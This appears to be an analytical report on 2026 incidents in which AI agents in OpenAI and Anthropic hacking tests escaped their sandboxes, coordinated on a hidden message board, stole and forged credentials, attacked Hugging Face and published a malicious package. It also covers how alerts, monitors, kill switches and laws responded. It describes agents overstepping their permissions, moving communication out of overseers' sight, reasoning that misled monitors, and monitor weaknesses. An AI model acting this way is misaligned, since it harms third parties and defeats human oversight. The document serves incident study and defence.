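Reading the records may cost more than storing them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their investigation used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. It covered about 1,300 transcripts as well as the message board, which works out to roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, reviewing Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts would cost about $2.8 billion, though the true figure would be much lower because the OpenAI transcripts were exceptionally long and the $400,000 also included experiments. Still, nobody can study millions of transcripts that closely. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*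 (2026) warns that collecting information does not reduce risk by itself, and that methods for analysing AI incidents are still at an early stage.

Trade secrecy is a better reason to restrict access to records than to delete them. Transcripts and harness code can reveal how a company builds its models. OpenAI dealt with this by giving Wijk and colleagues access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but letting them publish only 30 direct excerpts from the chains of thought. Ezell and his co-authors suggest similar on-site access for investigators who need to examine a model.

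### The minimum record of one package upload

Suppose a company publishes a small library called datekit on a public registry. It asks an agent to fix a bug and run the tests, but not to release anything. Forty-one minutes later, a new version appears on the registry. The following entries would be enough to trace it:

| Time (UTC) | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Run record | Run 57 starts in sandbox 9, with the model version and full instructions |
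| 09:00:02 | Identity log | Run 57 receives credential 118, which can upload datekit for two hours |
| 09:41:10 | Transcript | The model writes a tool call containing an upload command |
| 09:41:11 | Host log | An upload program starts in sandbox 9 and opens a file with hash H |
| 09:41:12 | Network log | Sandbox 9 connects to the registry and sends data |
| 09:41:14 | Publication record | The registry accepts datekit 2.4.1, with hash H, from credential 118 |

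A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing the file will almost certainly change the hash. The matching hashes show that the file in the sandbox was the one that strangers could install. The credential links the upload to run 57, and the network log makes it unlikely that someone stole the credential and used it from another machine.

If 200 agents had shared credential 118, the registry's entry would not show which one made the upload. Investigators would have to rely on times and network addresses, and might be unable to separate two uploads made in the same second. If the transcript showed a test command at 09:41:10 instead of an upload, they could find the conflict by checking the host log.

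The identity log shows that the agent had permission to upload, and the run record shows that its original instructions did not include uploading. These records are not enough to call the upload a control incident, because at 09:30 the agent might have received a new request from its user or read a web page containing hidden instructions to publish. To rule out these possibilities, the company has to keep everything the agent read before the upload.

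That part of the transcript is by far the largest and most sensitive item in the record. The company could delete it after a fixed period and keep the other entries for years at little cost. Before deleting it, the company should compare its uploads with the instructions its agents received, and save the full transcript of any run where the two don't match.

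## Why warnings did not lead to a timely response

Complete logs let investigators reconstruct an unwanted upload afterwards, but stopping an agent while it is still working takes four steps. First, a system records the action. Second, a program or a person picks out that record and alerts someone. Third, that person works out what the agent is doing and what it could access. Fourth, someone with the authority to stop the run decides to do so.

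FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* describes an exercise in which the security team detects an attacker using stolen credentials, but the analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. The official responsible for the affected service wants to know how disabling the account would affect operations. One team might call this exercise a success because the alert worked, while another would call it one only if somebody contained the attack.

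### OpenAI's alerts

People at OpenAI knew about some of the behaviour more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI does not say whether the team told anyone responsible for security.

The first automated alert in OpenAI's account came on 27 June, the day after agents had made themselves administrators of the package proxy. A security monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find services that respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the proxy to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

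On 27 June the tool raised the alert and the responders understood much of what was happening, so the failure was in the decision. Axios writes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs, but OpenAI did notice this one. OpenAI does not explain the advice. One possible reason is that people expect agents in a hacking test to scan networks, so once the alert was traced to the test, it may have seemed fully explained. But the agents had permission to exploit only one specified flaw in one program, and the internal network was not part of the task. Stopping the run that day would have ended it two days before the first confirmed case of agents running their own commands on the proxy.

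The second alert followed the proxy's outage. On 5 July responders recognised that someone had taken administrator-level control, and this time OpenAI acted quickly. It took the proxy offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog the next day.

However, these measures dealt with the proxy and did not change the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. The responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but the information had not reached these leaders. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and an agent was back on the internet just after midnight.

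Patching and rebuilding a server before restarting it is a normal response to a break-in, but it works less well when the break-in came from the company's own workload and the company is about to start that workload again. OpenAI now accepts that this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take several specialist teams.

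OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between the rebuild and 19 July, a period that covers the whole attack on Hugging Face. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI mentions no alert from that. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

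The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when the monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from accounts associated with the proxy. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. By then the agents had read the 956 stored secrets (at 14:43), taken over the machine the proxy ran on and created another administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that agents used these credentials, but an agent with access to its monitor could prevent later alerts.

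### Detection at Hugging Face and other victims

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, although it had much less information about the agents. Its system looks for anomalies in security data and uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise. Hugging Face reports that the system flagged the break-in by connecting several signals, none of which was enough to reveal the attack on its own.

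The understanding step was also simpler at Hugging Face. Responders at OpenAI could attribute hostile activity to a hacking test the company was running. Hugging Face had no such explanation for a stranger with administrator access to its clusters, and it was entitled to shut the stranger out.

Even so, the response came too late to prevent much. Agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July, and the company removed them on Monday. Its disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert, so it's unclear how much of the delay came before that alert. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay. OpenAI's three alerts also came on a Saturday and two Sundays, though OpenAI does not mention staffing as a cause.

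In Anthropic's cases, the operator discovered the incidents and Anthropic then notified the affected parties. In the Claude Opus 4.6 case, it notified them months after the event. A victim in that position cannot count on a prompt warning, because the operator may not know that anything has happened.

### Monitors tested on past incidents

After the incidents, both companies checked whether monitors they now use, or use elsewhere, would have caught the agents.

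OpenAI reports that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. At the time, the company focused this monitoring more on its staff's use of coding agents than on research runs. OpenAI also experimented with the review system from its coding product, in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions. Preliminary results showed that this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

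The first claim is plausible, because many of the agents wrote openly that Hugging Face was out of bounds. But OpenAI gives no detection rate, number of runs or figure for false alarms. An extra day's warning would not have been enough by itself, because the port-sweep alert arrived two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it.

Anthropic gives more detail. It replayed the three incidents it had disclosed in July through several kinds of monitor. Its new blocking monitors, which it built to stop sandbox escapes as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably, although Anthropic gives no rates for them. The results for two other monitors were mixed:

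| Monitor | Mythos 5 (PyPI) | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode, which checks actions before they run | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident, but only where the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

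The offline monitor is mainly a Claude Opus 4.8 model instructed to look for sabotage and unusual recklessness, followed by a second filter. In the PyPI run, Mythos 5's references to a simulation misled the monitor. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning, leaving only the instructions, tool calls and results, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%.

Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, though. The monitor caught the internal research model only because it had noticed the harm and written about it. The monitor did not flag the model's tool calls or their results, perhaps because they did not clearly show that anyone had been harmed. A safer design would judge the actions twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and raise an alert if they looked dangerous either time, though this would also produce more false alarms.

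Anthropic's explanation for auto mode's 7% is similar to the one suggested for OpenAI's decision on 27 June. Anthropic thinks the research model's run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, and the classifier was instructed not to block intended exercise activity. Labelling activity as a hacking test can make real attacks look acceptable to both people and monitors.

An agent may keep trying after a block. In a few reruns, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a similar action, which auto mode blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. After three blocks in a row, auto mode prompts the user for approval, and Anthropic thinks attacks as long as these could hardly have continued without the user knowing. But in an unattended test, there may be no user to answer.

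### Why replays overstate performance

A monitor that catches a known incident may still miss the next one, because its designers can adjust its instructions until it works on that particular transcript. Anthropic's offline monitor provides useful evidence because it was designed to detect reckless behaviour in general, not these three runs specifically. Even so, one model's excuse influenced its assessment, and it relied on another model's admission of what it had done.

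A replay also can't show how the agent would respond to the monitor, because the agent in the transcript never encountered it. A live agent may notice that something is blocking it and look for a way around it, as Mythos 5 did. The reruns give some evidence of how an agent would respond, but Anthropic calls them limited.

A replay can show when a page would have gone out, but not whether the person who received it would have understood it or stopped the run. OpenAI's first alert is the obvious example. An unannounced drill, with a real page sent to staff on a Sunday, would test those steps better.

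Replays are still worth doing because a monitor that misses a known incident needs improvement. Without a replay, Anthropic might not have learned how badly a model's reasoning could mislead its monitor.

### The cost of false alarms

Making monitors more sensitive is the simplest way to catch more incidents, but it can also stop hacking tests from running. Anthropic tested three versions of the classifiers that normally stop customers from using Claude for hacking. All three flagged more than 40% of the steps in each incident, including many from before the model reached the internet, and one flag is enough to end a session. But the classifiers also reacted to the opening instructions, which described a hacking exercise, so they would have stopped the test before it began. Anthropic leaves both these classifiers and auto mode out of its hacking evaluations because they flag too much.

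Even a monitor with a low error rate produces many false alarms when it watches many agents. If a company ran 50,000 agents in a week and five left their sandboxes, a monitor that caught all five and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 500 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. If each alarm took half an hour to check, staff would spend about 250 hours on the false ones. They would also learn that almost every alarm is harmless, and would probably check the next one less carefully.

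Better signals can reduce this trade-off. In a hacking test, a connection to the public internet from a machine that shouldn't have one is much stronger evidence of a problem than an attack command, because the agent is supposed to attack something. Anthropic's newer monitors halt a run if the model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly gets online. They would be less useful where testers have connected the agent on purpose, as AISI did, because the connection would be normal.

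The harm from a false alarm also depends on the setting. Pausing a test wastes some computing time and annoys researchers waiting for results, but pausing an agent that keeps a customer's service running could cause an outage. Developers therefore have good reason to accept many more false alarms in tests than in their products.

### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI has responded with rules for how quickly staff should act on alerts. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as one about a broken security boundary, page someone at any hour who may end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

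The new rule requires a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June someone apparently needed a reason to stop it. The rule also establishes in advance that whoever is paged has the authority to act.

Under the rule, the pause on 19 July would have come by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets, even if notification had taken the full 30 minutes and the decision another 30.

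The rule's effect on 27 June is less certain. Read literally, it would have required a pause, because responders confirmed that the activity was real and the alert was therefore not false. But staff who believe that a hacking test explains the activity might call the alert a false positive and carry on. OpenAI should define a false positive as an alert raised when the agent stayed within its limits, so that staff do not dismiss an alert just because they know its cause.

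Some harm happens too quickly for any rule of this kind. On 11 July, Hugging Face's server disclosed internal settings three minutes after an agent uploaded a malicious dataset, and live credentials were on the message board within half an hour of the upload. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. According to MeriTalk, participants at NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. The 30-minute rule is better suited to campaigns in which an early theft leads to further steps over hours or days.

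OpenAI is still working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page, and on a scale for deciding which behaviours require escalation, which would include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. It also plans to specify which teams must take part and who decides on pausing, isolating systems, notifying outsiders and restarting. The decision to restart is particularly important because the restart on 7 July gave the agents another opportunity.

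### The US agencies' recommendations

NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance in October 2026 with ten voluntary practices for preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Several correspond closely to what went wrong at OpenAI.

Before a run starts, operators should limit each agent's access to what its task needs and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. They should also hold drills, score the severity of incidents and give outsiders a way to report problems. According to The Vanguard USA, a run should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. OpenAI's experience suggests that this safeguard can fail when nobody tells those leaders about a risk.

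For detection, National Law Review lists the following recommendations:

- define the boundary and permitted actions for each agent;
- monitor the model, harness, host and network, including the model's reasoning, with some of the monitoring in real time;
- keep agents away from the monitors and their logs;
- place canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't;
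- attack the monitors in tests, and treat the text they read as a possible attack on them.

Canaries should produce few false alarms, because an agent doing its assigned work has little reason to touch one. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires. The advice to test monitors by attacking them is sound, but the tests should include sincere-sounding mistakes as well as deliberate tricks. Anthropic found no attempt by Mythos 5 to hide its actions, yet the model's excuses for them still misled the monitor.

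The agencies recommend that when something goes wrong, operators automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and investigate whether those agents were involved. They also want a shutdown policy for cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. They recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from outside the agent's family cross-check them. Operators should then revoke the credentials the agent reached, rebuild compromised systems and remove any hidden routes back in.

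Before restarting, operators should confirm that the monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They should record the risk they are accepting. If the incident happened in training, the recovery should not reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it better. Rebuilding OpenAI's proxy did not undo what the internal model had already learned.

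The reporting practices cover the affected parties, the government and the public. Operators should notify every organisation whose systems an agent compromised, even if the agent used those systems only to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with the organisation's responders.

### Identity logs and the victim's side

The Mitiga executive criticised the guidance in TechRadar for leaving identity out of the layers to monitor. The events of 19 July support that criticism, because the alert that exposed OpenAI's agents concerned unusual identity-related requests. Monitoring the four layers the guidance does name might also have caught the agents.

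The guidance does address part of this gap by recommending limited permissions and the revocation of credentials. ExecutiveGov reports that the guidance also refers readers to a separate CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens, and that participants at NIST's workshop wanted better management of the accounts that agents use. Operators need identity data as well as the model's reasoning, because an agent can take a bad action with a valid login, and its reasoning can look plausible even when the login is stolen.

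The executive's larger complaint is that the guidance addresses organisations that train and test agents, while none of the victims on his list was training or testing one when an agent reached it. He proposes ten changes for companies in the victims' position. A company would learn how each agent account normally behaves in its cloud services, code and data, and set alerts for anything different. After an incident, it would search for whatever the agent had left behind, such as published packages, new app permissions or notes for other agents. Before switching an agent back on, it would also replay the incident to check that its own alerts catch it, rather than rely on the vendor's assurance that the model is fixed.

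He also points out that the guidance tells a developer to revoke only the credentials it controls. A victim has to revoke the rest, which it can't do until it knows about the breach.

These proposals mostly suit companies that have deployed an agent and know which account it uses. Hugging Face had not deployed the agents that attacked it, and they first got in using its users' credentials. A record of how those users normally behaved might have helped, but the company would have been looking for any kind of intruder. For such an organisation, ordinary intrusion detection that works at weekends is probably a more urgent investment.

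## What it takes to stop an agent

Someone who decides to stop an agent still has to work out what to switch off. Ending a program takes seconds, but by then the agent may have copied credentials, planted software on other people's machines or published a package that others have installed. OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs on the afternoon of 19 July 2026. Ten days later it was shutting down another version of the model family behind most of the attack.

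### Seven mechanisms

The term "kill switch" can refer to at least seven mechanisms.

| Target | Who can stop it | Speed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool call | The operator, through the harness or a monitor | Before the call runs | The agent, which can try something else |
| One run | The operator or whoever controls the host | Seconds | Other runs, and whatever the agent has changed elsewhere |
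| Every run of one type | The operator | Minutes with a central tool, hours at OpenAI in July | Other types of run that use the same model |
| A credential | The organisation that issued it | Seconds, though some tokens work until they expire | Other credentials that the agent copied or created |
| Network access | Whoever runs the agent's network, or the platform it is attacking | Minutes | The agent, and programs it planted beyond the cut |
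| A published package or file | The registry or platform | About an hour in the PyPI case | Copies that people have already installed, and the agent |
| A model, everywhere | The developer, if nobody else has the weights | Days at OpenAI in July | Keys and files that the model's agents left behind |

The times for OpenAI and PyPI come from the 2026 incidents. The others are rough estimates for an operator that has prepared.

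Ending one run would have made little difference to the attack on Hugging Face, because any other agent on the message board could have continued from the stopped agent's notes. Even ending all the runs would have left the agents' control program on Hugging Face's workers, where it would have kept checking for new commands.

An agent can also leave internal systems exposed after it stops. According to OpenAI, agents created public load balancers in its cloud account on 19 July. These gateways pass internet traffic to internal machines and keep working after the agent that created them has stopped.

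A developer can disable a model everywhere only if it controls every copy. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse all requests to it. Nobody can disable every copy of GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used in its investigation, because anyone can download the weights and run them.

### OpenAI's shutdown in July

OpenAI had already tried a narrower response in early July, when it repaired the package proxy but restarted the hacking tests. The agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

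The second response began at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, when staff started ending the active ExploitGym runs and disabling the test across the research environment. By the next day, any attempt to launch ExploitGym failed automatically.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed what the agents had built. They terminated six pods (groups of containers that a cluster runs as a unit), disabled 311 repositories in the package proxy that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. One administrator account, which an agent had created at 16:48 on 19 July, lasted until 00:55, more than seven hours after staff began ending the runs. Anyone with its login could have used it in the meantime.

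OpenAI also closed the agents' routes out of the research environment where the tests ran. It initially denied all outbound network access to workloads there and required each one to run inside a small virtual machine. It blocked access to the package proxy and later removed the proxy from the environment. Staff wiped the machines they knew agents had compromised and started rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. These steps also affected researchers whose agents had done nothing wrong, because the whole environment had relied on the proxy for software.

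Shutting down the model took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the internal model's family were shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) related to the internal model and models derived from it. It does not explain why any of this work was still running after the reported shutdown. The earlier shutdown may have covered only some kinds of work, or the reports may have been incomplete.

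On 28 July OpenAI announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The next day, staff shut down another checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) from the same family. It had been receiving little traffic. The announcement may still have been accurate, because it referred only to the prototype. But the discovery of this checkpoint suggests that OpenAI did not have a complete list of the family's versions and where they were running. A company that received a government stop order would need such a list too.

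OpenAI has since moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies researchers had been using and begun changing the encryption keys. It decides case by case whether a workload may restart, and sets conditions on the workload's network access, prompts and monitoring.

OpenAI describes no similar shutdown for GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model in the attack, and relied instead on blocking the test and closing the routes out. This is defensible if the test conditions caused the behaviour, and OpenAI's reruns with clearer instructions offer some support for this. But it would be a poor choice if the model behaved the same way in ordinary use.

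### Keys that outlast the agents

Deleting an agent's account does not help much if the agent has stolen the key the system uses to sign its tokens. OpenAI's package proxy accepted tokens signed with its secret key, so anyone with a copy of the key could make new tokens that looked genuine, including tokens with administrator rights.

On 13 July agents ran code on the proxy, stole this key and used it to forge an administrator token. Six days later, a different internal model found key material in the proxy's cache, which let its agents forge one too. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to keep a program hidden on the proxy, because they could create a new credential at any time.

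Ending every run on the evening of 13 July would not have prevented this, because the agents that stole the key and the agents that used it did not need to be running at the same time. Removing the administrator accounts would not have been enough, since a forged token works without them.

The remedy is to replace the signing key, so that the server rejects every token signed with the old one, and to search for copies of anything else the agents stored. Replacing the key also locks out legitimate users until they get new tokens, which makes it tempting to delete only the suspicious accounts.

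Hugging Face had a similar problem. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, agents recovered a signing key from its systems and made their own short-lived tokens, so cancelling any one token would have achieved little. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an August essay, mentions one stored secret that contained 136 keys. After thefts on that scale, responders cannot safely revoke only the credentials they have seen an agent use. Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their access tokens.

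### The shutdown tooling OpenAI is building

OpenAI says it is developing company-wide tools to find and halt test workloads by workload type, agent type or task. Responders would use them to stop tests "quickly and conclusively". The plan implies that responders could not do this in July.

Selecting runs to halt only by task or only by model would have missed some agents. Halting every ExploitGym run would have missed the agents that attacked the proxy in May, because they had office and research tasks. Halting every run of the internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed a different model that used the stored key on 19 July. Responders would probably need to select runs by several criteria at once, or halt everything that could reach the proxy.

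The tools also depend on accurate labels. If a researcher copies a checkpoint and renames the copy, a search for the old name won't find it. Recording each model's origin when someone creates or copies it could allow one instruction to reach the model and everything derived from it.

OpenAI improved its shutdown systems while it paused training frontier models in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The article does not describe the improvements or say whether the company-wide tools are finished.

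### Stops by registries and victims

PyPI acted much faster than any developer did in these cases. According to Anthropic, PyPI's security systems automatically removed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package after it had been online for about an hour.

Removing the package from PyPI did not stop the agent, which took more than 400 actions after the package first went online. PyPI could withdraw the package and refuse the agent's uploads, but it had no control over the agent. The run ended only because the session timed out.

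A time limit of this kind is a useful last resort because it needs no alert and nobody on call, but it is crude. Anthropic reports that the runs in its four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which is long enough to do serious damage.

Withdrawing a package also doesn't delete the copies that others already have. A company's package proxy may keep supplying its stored copy after the registry has deleted the original, so the proxy's administrators have to receive the warning and then remove that copy separately.

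Hugging Face's staff had a harder job than PyPI's. noze reports that by the time they cut network access on 13 July, the agents had set up self-restarting programs on eleven machines. The agents sent commands through public services, using more than a hundred single-use addresses at one of them, so blocking addresses one at a time would not have worked. The company closed the two routes the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and tightened the rules on what its clusters could run.

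These measures protected Hugging Face but left the agents running at OpenAI. Six days after the cutoff, agents there were taking over OpenAI's own machines. A victim can shut an agent out of its own systems, but only the operator or developer can stop the agent from trying elsewhere, and on 13 July Hugging Face did not know whom to call.

### Halts and pauses by developers

On 23 July, the day it started reviewing old transcripts, Anthropic found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and immediately stopped all its hacking evaluations. It confirmed the first three incidents the next day. The halt came too late for the affected organisations, since the earliest incident found by then dated from April, but it prevented any further evaluation from running on a misconfigured network while staff investigated. It also caused relatively little disruption, because no customer depended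 on the tests.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. After a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, OpenAI suspended training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counts this as the company's second halt in three months and quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

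The pause probably began before the public heard of it. Condon describes the decision as coming hours after OpenAI disclosed the government-website incidents on Friday 25 September, but OpenAI later said that it resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which puts the start at about 20 September.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune reports that they found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them leave sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these before restarting. It concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

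As of late October, OpenAI had resumed training and internal use of the models, with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The same article reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

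A voluntary pause like this allows time for repairs, and this one led to some. But OpenAI decided when to start it, which work it covered and when the safeguards were good enough to end it.

### A time budget for the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Over those nearly 108 hours, the agents averaged about 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds. By noze's figures, the daily count rose from 1,135 on 10 July to 7,677 on 11 July, or about 320 an hour, when the agents broke into the production systems.

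Each hour of delay therefore allowed about 160 more actions on average, and twice as many on the busiest day. But most of the actions failed, according to Forlini, so their number is a poor measure of harm. A better measure is what the agents had gained by a given time. The times below, from OpenAI and noze, start with the first command an agent ran on a Hugging Face worker.

| Time (UTC) | Time since first command | What the agents had |
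|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 16:07 | 0 | Control of one worker |
| 17:58 | 1 h 51 min | Cloud credentials from several workers |
| 19:32 | 3 h 25 min | A private key for code repositories |
| 19:53 | 3 h 46 min | Full control of an underlying machine |
| 20:18 | 4 h 11 min | A key to the company's private network |
| 22:43 | 6 h 36 min | A credential with administrator rights in several clusters |
| 12 July, early morning | Under 13 h | Administrative and machine-level access across several clusters |

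If an alert had sounded at the first command and staff had cut the workers off an hour later, at 17:07, the agents would have lost their access before they collected the cloud credentials, with about twelve of the 13 hours remaining. On 19 July, OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes to get from its alert to the first stopped run. With the same delay here, staff would have cut the workers off at 21:41. By then the agents already had full control of one machine and the key to the private network, but not yet the administrator credential.

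The one-hour budget is optimistic because it assumes an alert at the first command, and few alerts come that early. It also starts too late in one respect, because production credentials from a Hugging Face worker had been on the agents' message board since 05:04 that morning, eleven hours before any agent ran a command at Hugging Face. Cutting off the workers at 17:07 would have left those credentials usable, so responders would also have had to revoke them within the hour.

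The budget also does not apply to losses as fast as the one at PocketOS. For those, a stop is useful only if it blocks the call or delays its effect.

### Stops that don't need the agent's help

The easiest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop, and this sometimes works. But the reminders that Anthropic added to the PyPI transcript quickly lost their effect. After one further turn of its own work, Mythos 5 stopped just 55% of the time. Asking the model about its behaviour was even less effective. When it admitted that its actions might do real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it stopped or cut back its actions only 7% of the time.

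In some experiments, models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down. But a stop can fail even if the agent doesn't resist it. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's agents replaced a helper program in its test environment with a version it controlled, apparently to get at the answer to its task. A stop command that relied on that program might never have arrived.

An emergency stop should work from somewhere the agent can't reach, such as the host, the network or the service that issues its credentials. The people who operate it also need logins that the agents can't read, unlike the credentials for OpenAI's monitoring sensors. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security goal, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them.

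The weakness that METR and Redwood Research found shows that monitors can fail too. An operator can allow for this by giving an agent access that expires every few minutes unless a separate system renews it. If the monitor stops reporting, the renewals stop and the agent loses access, even if nobody notices. OpenAI's plan to end tests when nobody answers a page works similarly.

### Practising a shutdown

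A drill would show whether an emergency stop works before anyone needs it. The operator could start a few hundred harmless agents, give them test credentials and let some of them create accounts and start programs on other machines. Someone outside the team would then order a halt. Staff would record when the last agent acted, when the last credential stopped working and what was still running the next day.

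Such a drill would have tested the parts of OpenAI's response that took longest. OpenAI's exercise during the September pause mainly tested whether agents could escape and whether monitors would detect them. The published accounts don't give the time a full shutdown would now take.

A drill should also include outside parties. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recommends giving whoever is in charge of an incident a tested way to contact an affected company. It also argues for stopping a run that crosses a security boundary, even if the behaviour looks scientifically interesting. Researchers who study agents may be reluctant to stop such a run, so it makes sense to agree on the rule before the run starts.

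### Leaving things in a safe state

A badly planned stop can cause harm. If someone stops an agent halfway through moving customer records from an old database to a new one, the records will be split between the two, and the company's website may fail to find some of them. A safer design would divide the work into small steps that either finish completely or change nothing. After a stop, a person or an ordinary script could continue from the last finished step.

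The operator might let the agent finish its current step, but only up to a deadline that the host enforces, because the agent could otherwise prolong the step indefinitely. If the agent is already attacking something, the operator should stop it immediately and repair the unfinished work later.

The order of shutdown also matters. During an exercise, Anthropic's internal research model strayed onto the public internet while looking for a target that had already been switched off. Stopping the agent first would have avoided this. When there is time, freezing a sandbox is better than deleting it, because the frozen copy preserves evidence and makes it easier to resume work if the alarm was false.

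### The cost of stopping the wrong agent

Operators have to decide whether to stop an agent before they know whether an alarm is real. Let p be the probability that the agent is doing something dangerous, L the loss that a stop would prevent, and C the loss from stopping an agent that was behaving properly. Stopping is worthwhile on average if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently if p is greater than C ÷ (C + L).

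Suppose a wrongful stop in a test wastes $2,000 of computing and staff time, while a real escape would cause $500,000 of damage. The operator should stop the agent if the chance of an escape is above about 0.4%, so each alarm would justify a stop even if 99 out of 100 alarms were false. If the agent instead runs a shop's payments and a wrongful stop costs $100,000 in lost sales, the threshold rises to about 17%. The same alarm would then justify a quick check but not an immediate shutdown.

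These figures are invented, and L is very hard to estimate for an agent that might reach other companies. An operator may also be tempted to leave out other people's losses. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the ExploitGym run continue saved the company some disruption, but Hugging Face bore much of the later losses.

Registries make a similar trade-off. Automatically removing a malicious package that nobody uses from PyPI does almost no harm, but removing a popular package by mistake could break software builds at thousands of companies. A registry could reasonably act on weaker evidence against a new package from a new account, like the one Mythos 5 had published.

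A narrower stop does less harm if it turns out to be a mistake. An operator could pause an agent instead of ending its run, or block it from publishing while it continues other work. Giving each agent its own credentials also helps, because after a single alert responders may be unwilling to revoke a login that every agent shares.

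## Which incidents the law requires developers to report

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff discovered that agents in a hacking test were using the company's package proxy to reach other parts of its network. Probably no law required OpenAI to report this to anyone outside the company. California's reporting law was already in force, but it mainly covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules are somewhat broader, and two bills in Congress would cover much less serious incidents. In October, the White House demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately.

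### The three state laws

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the California law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy most of California's definitions. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final amendments in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

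| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
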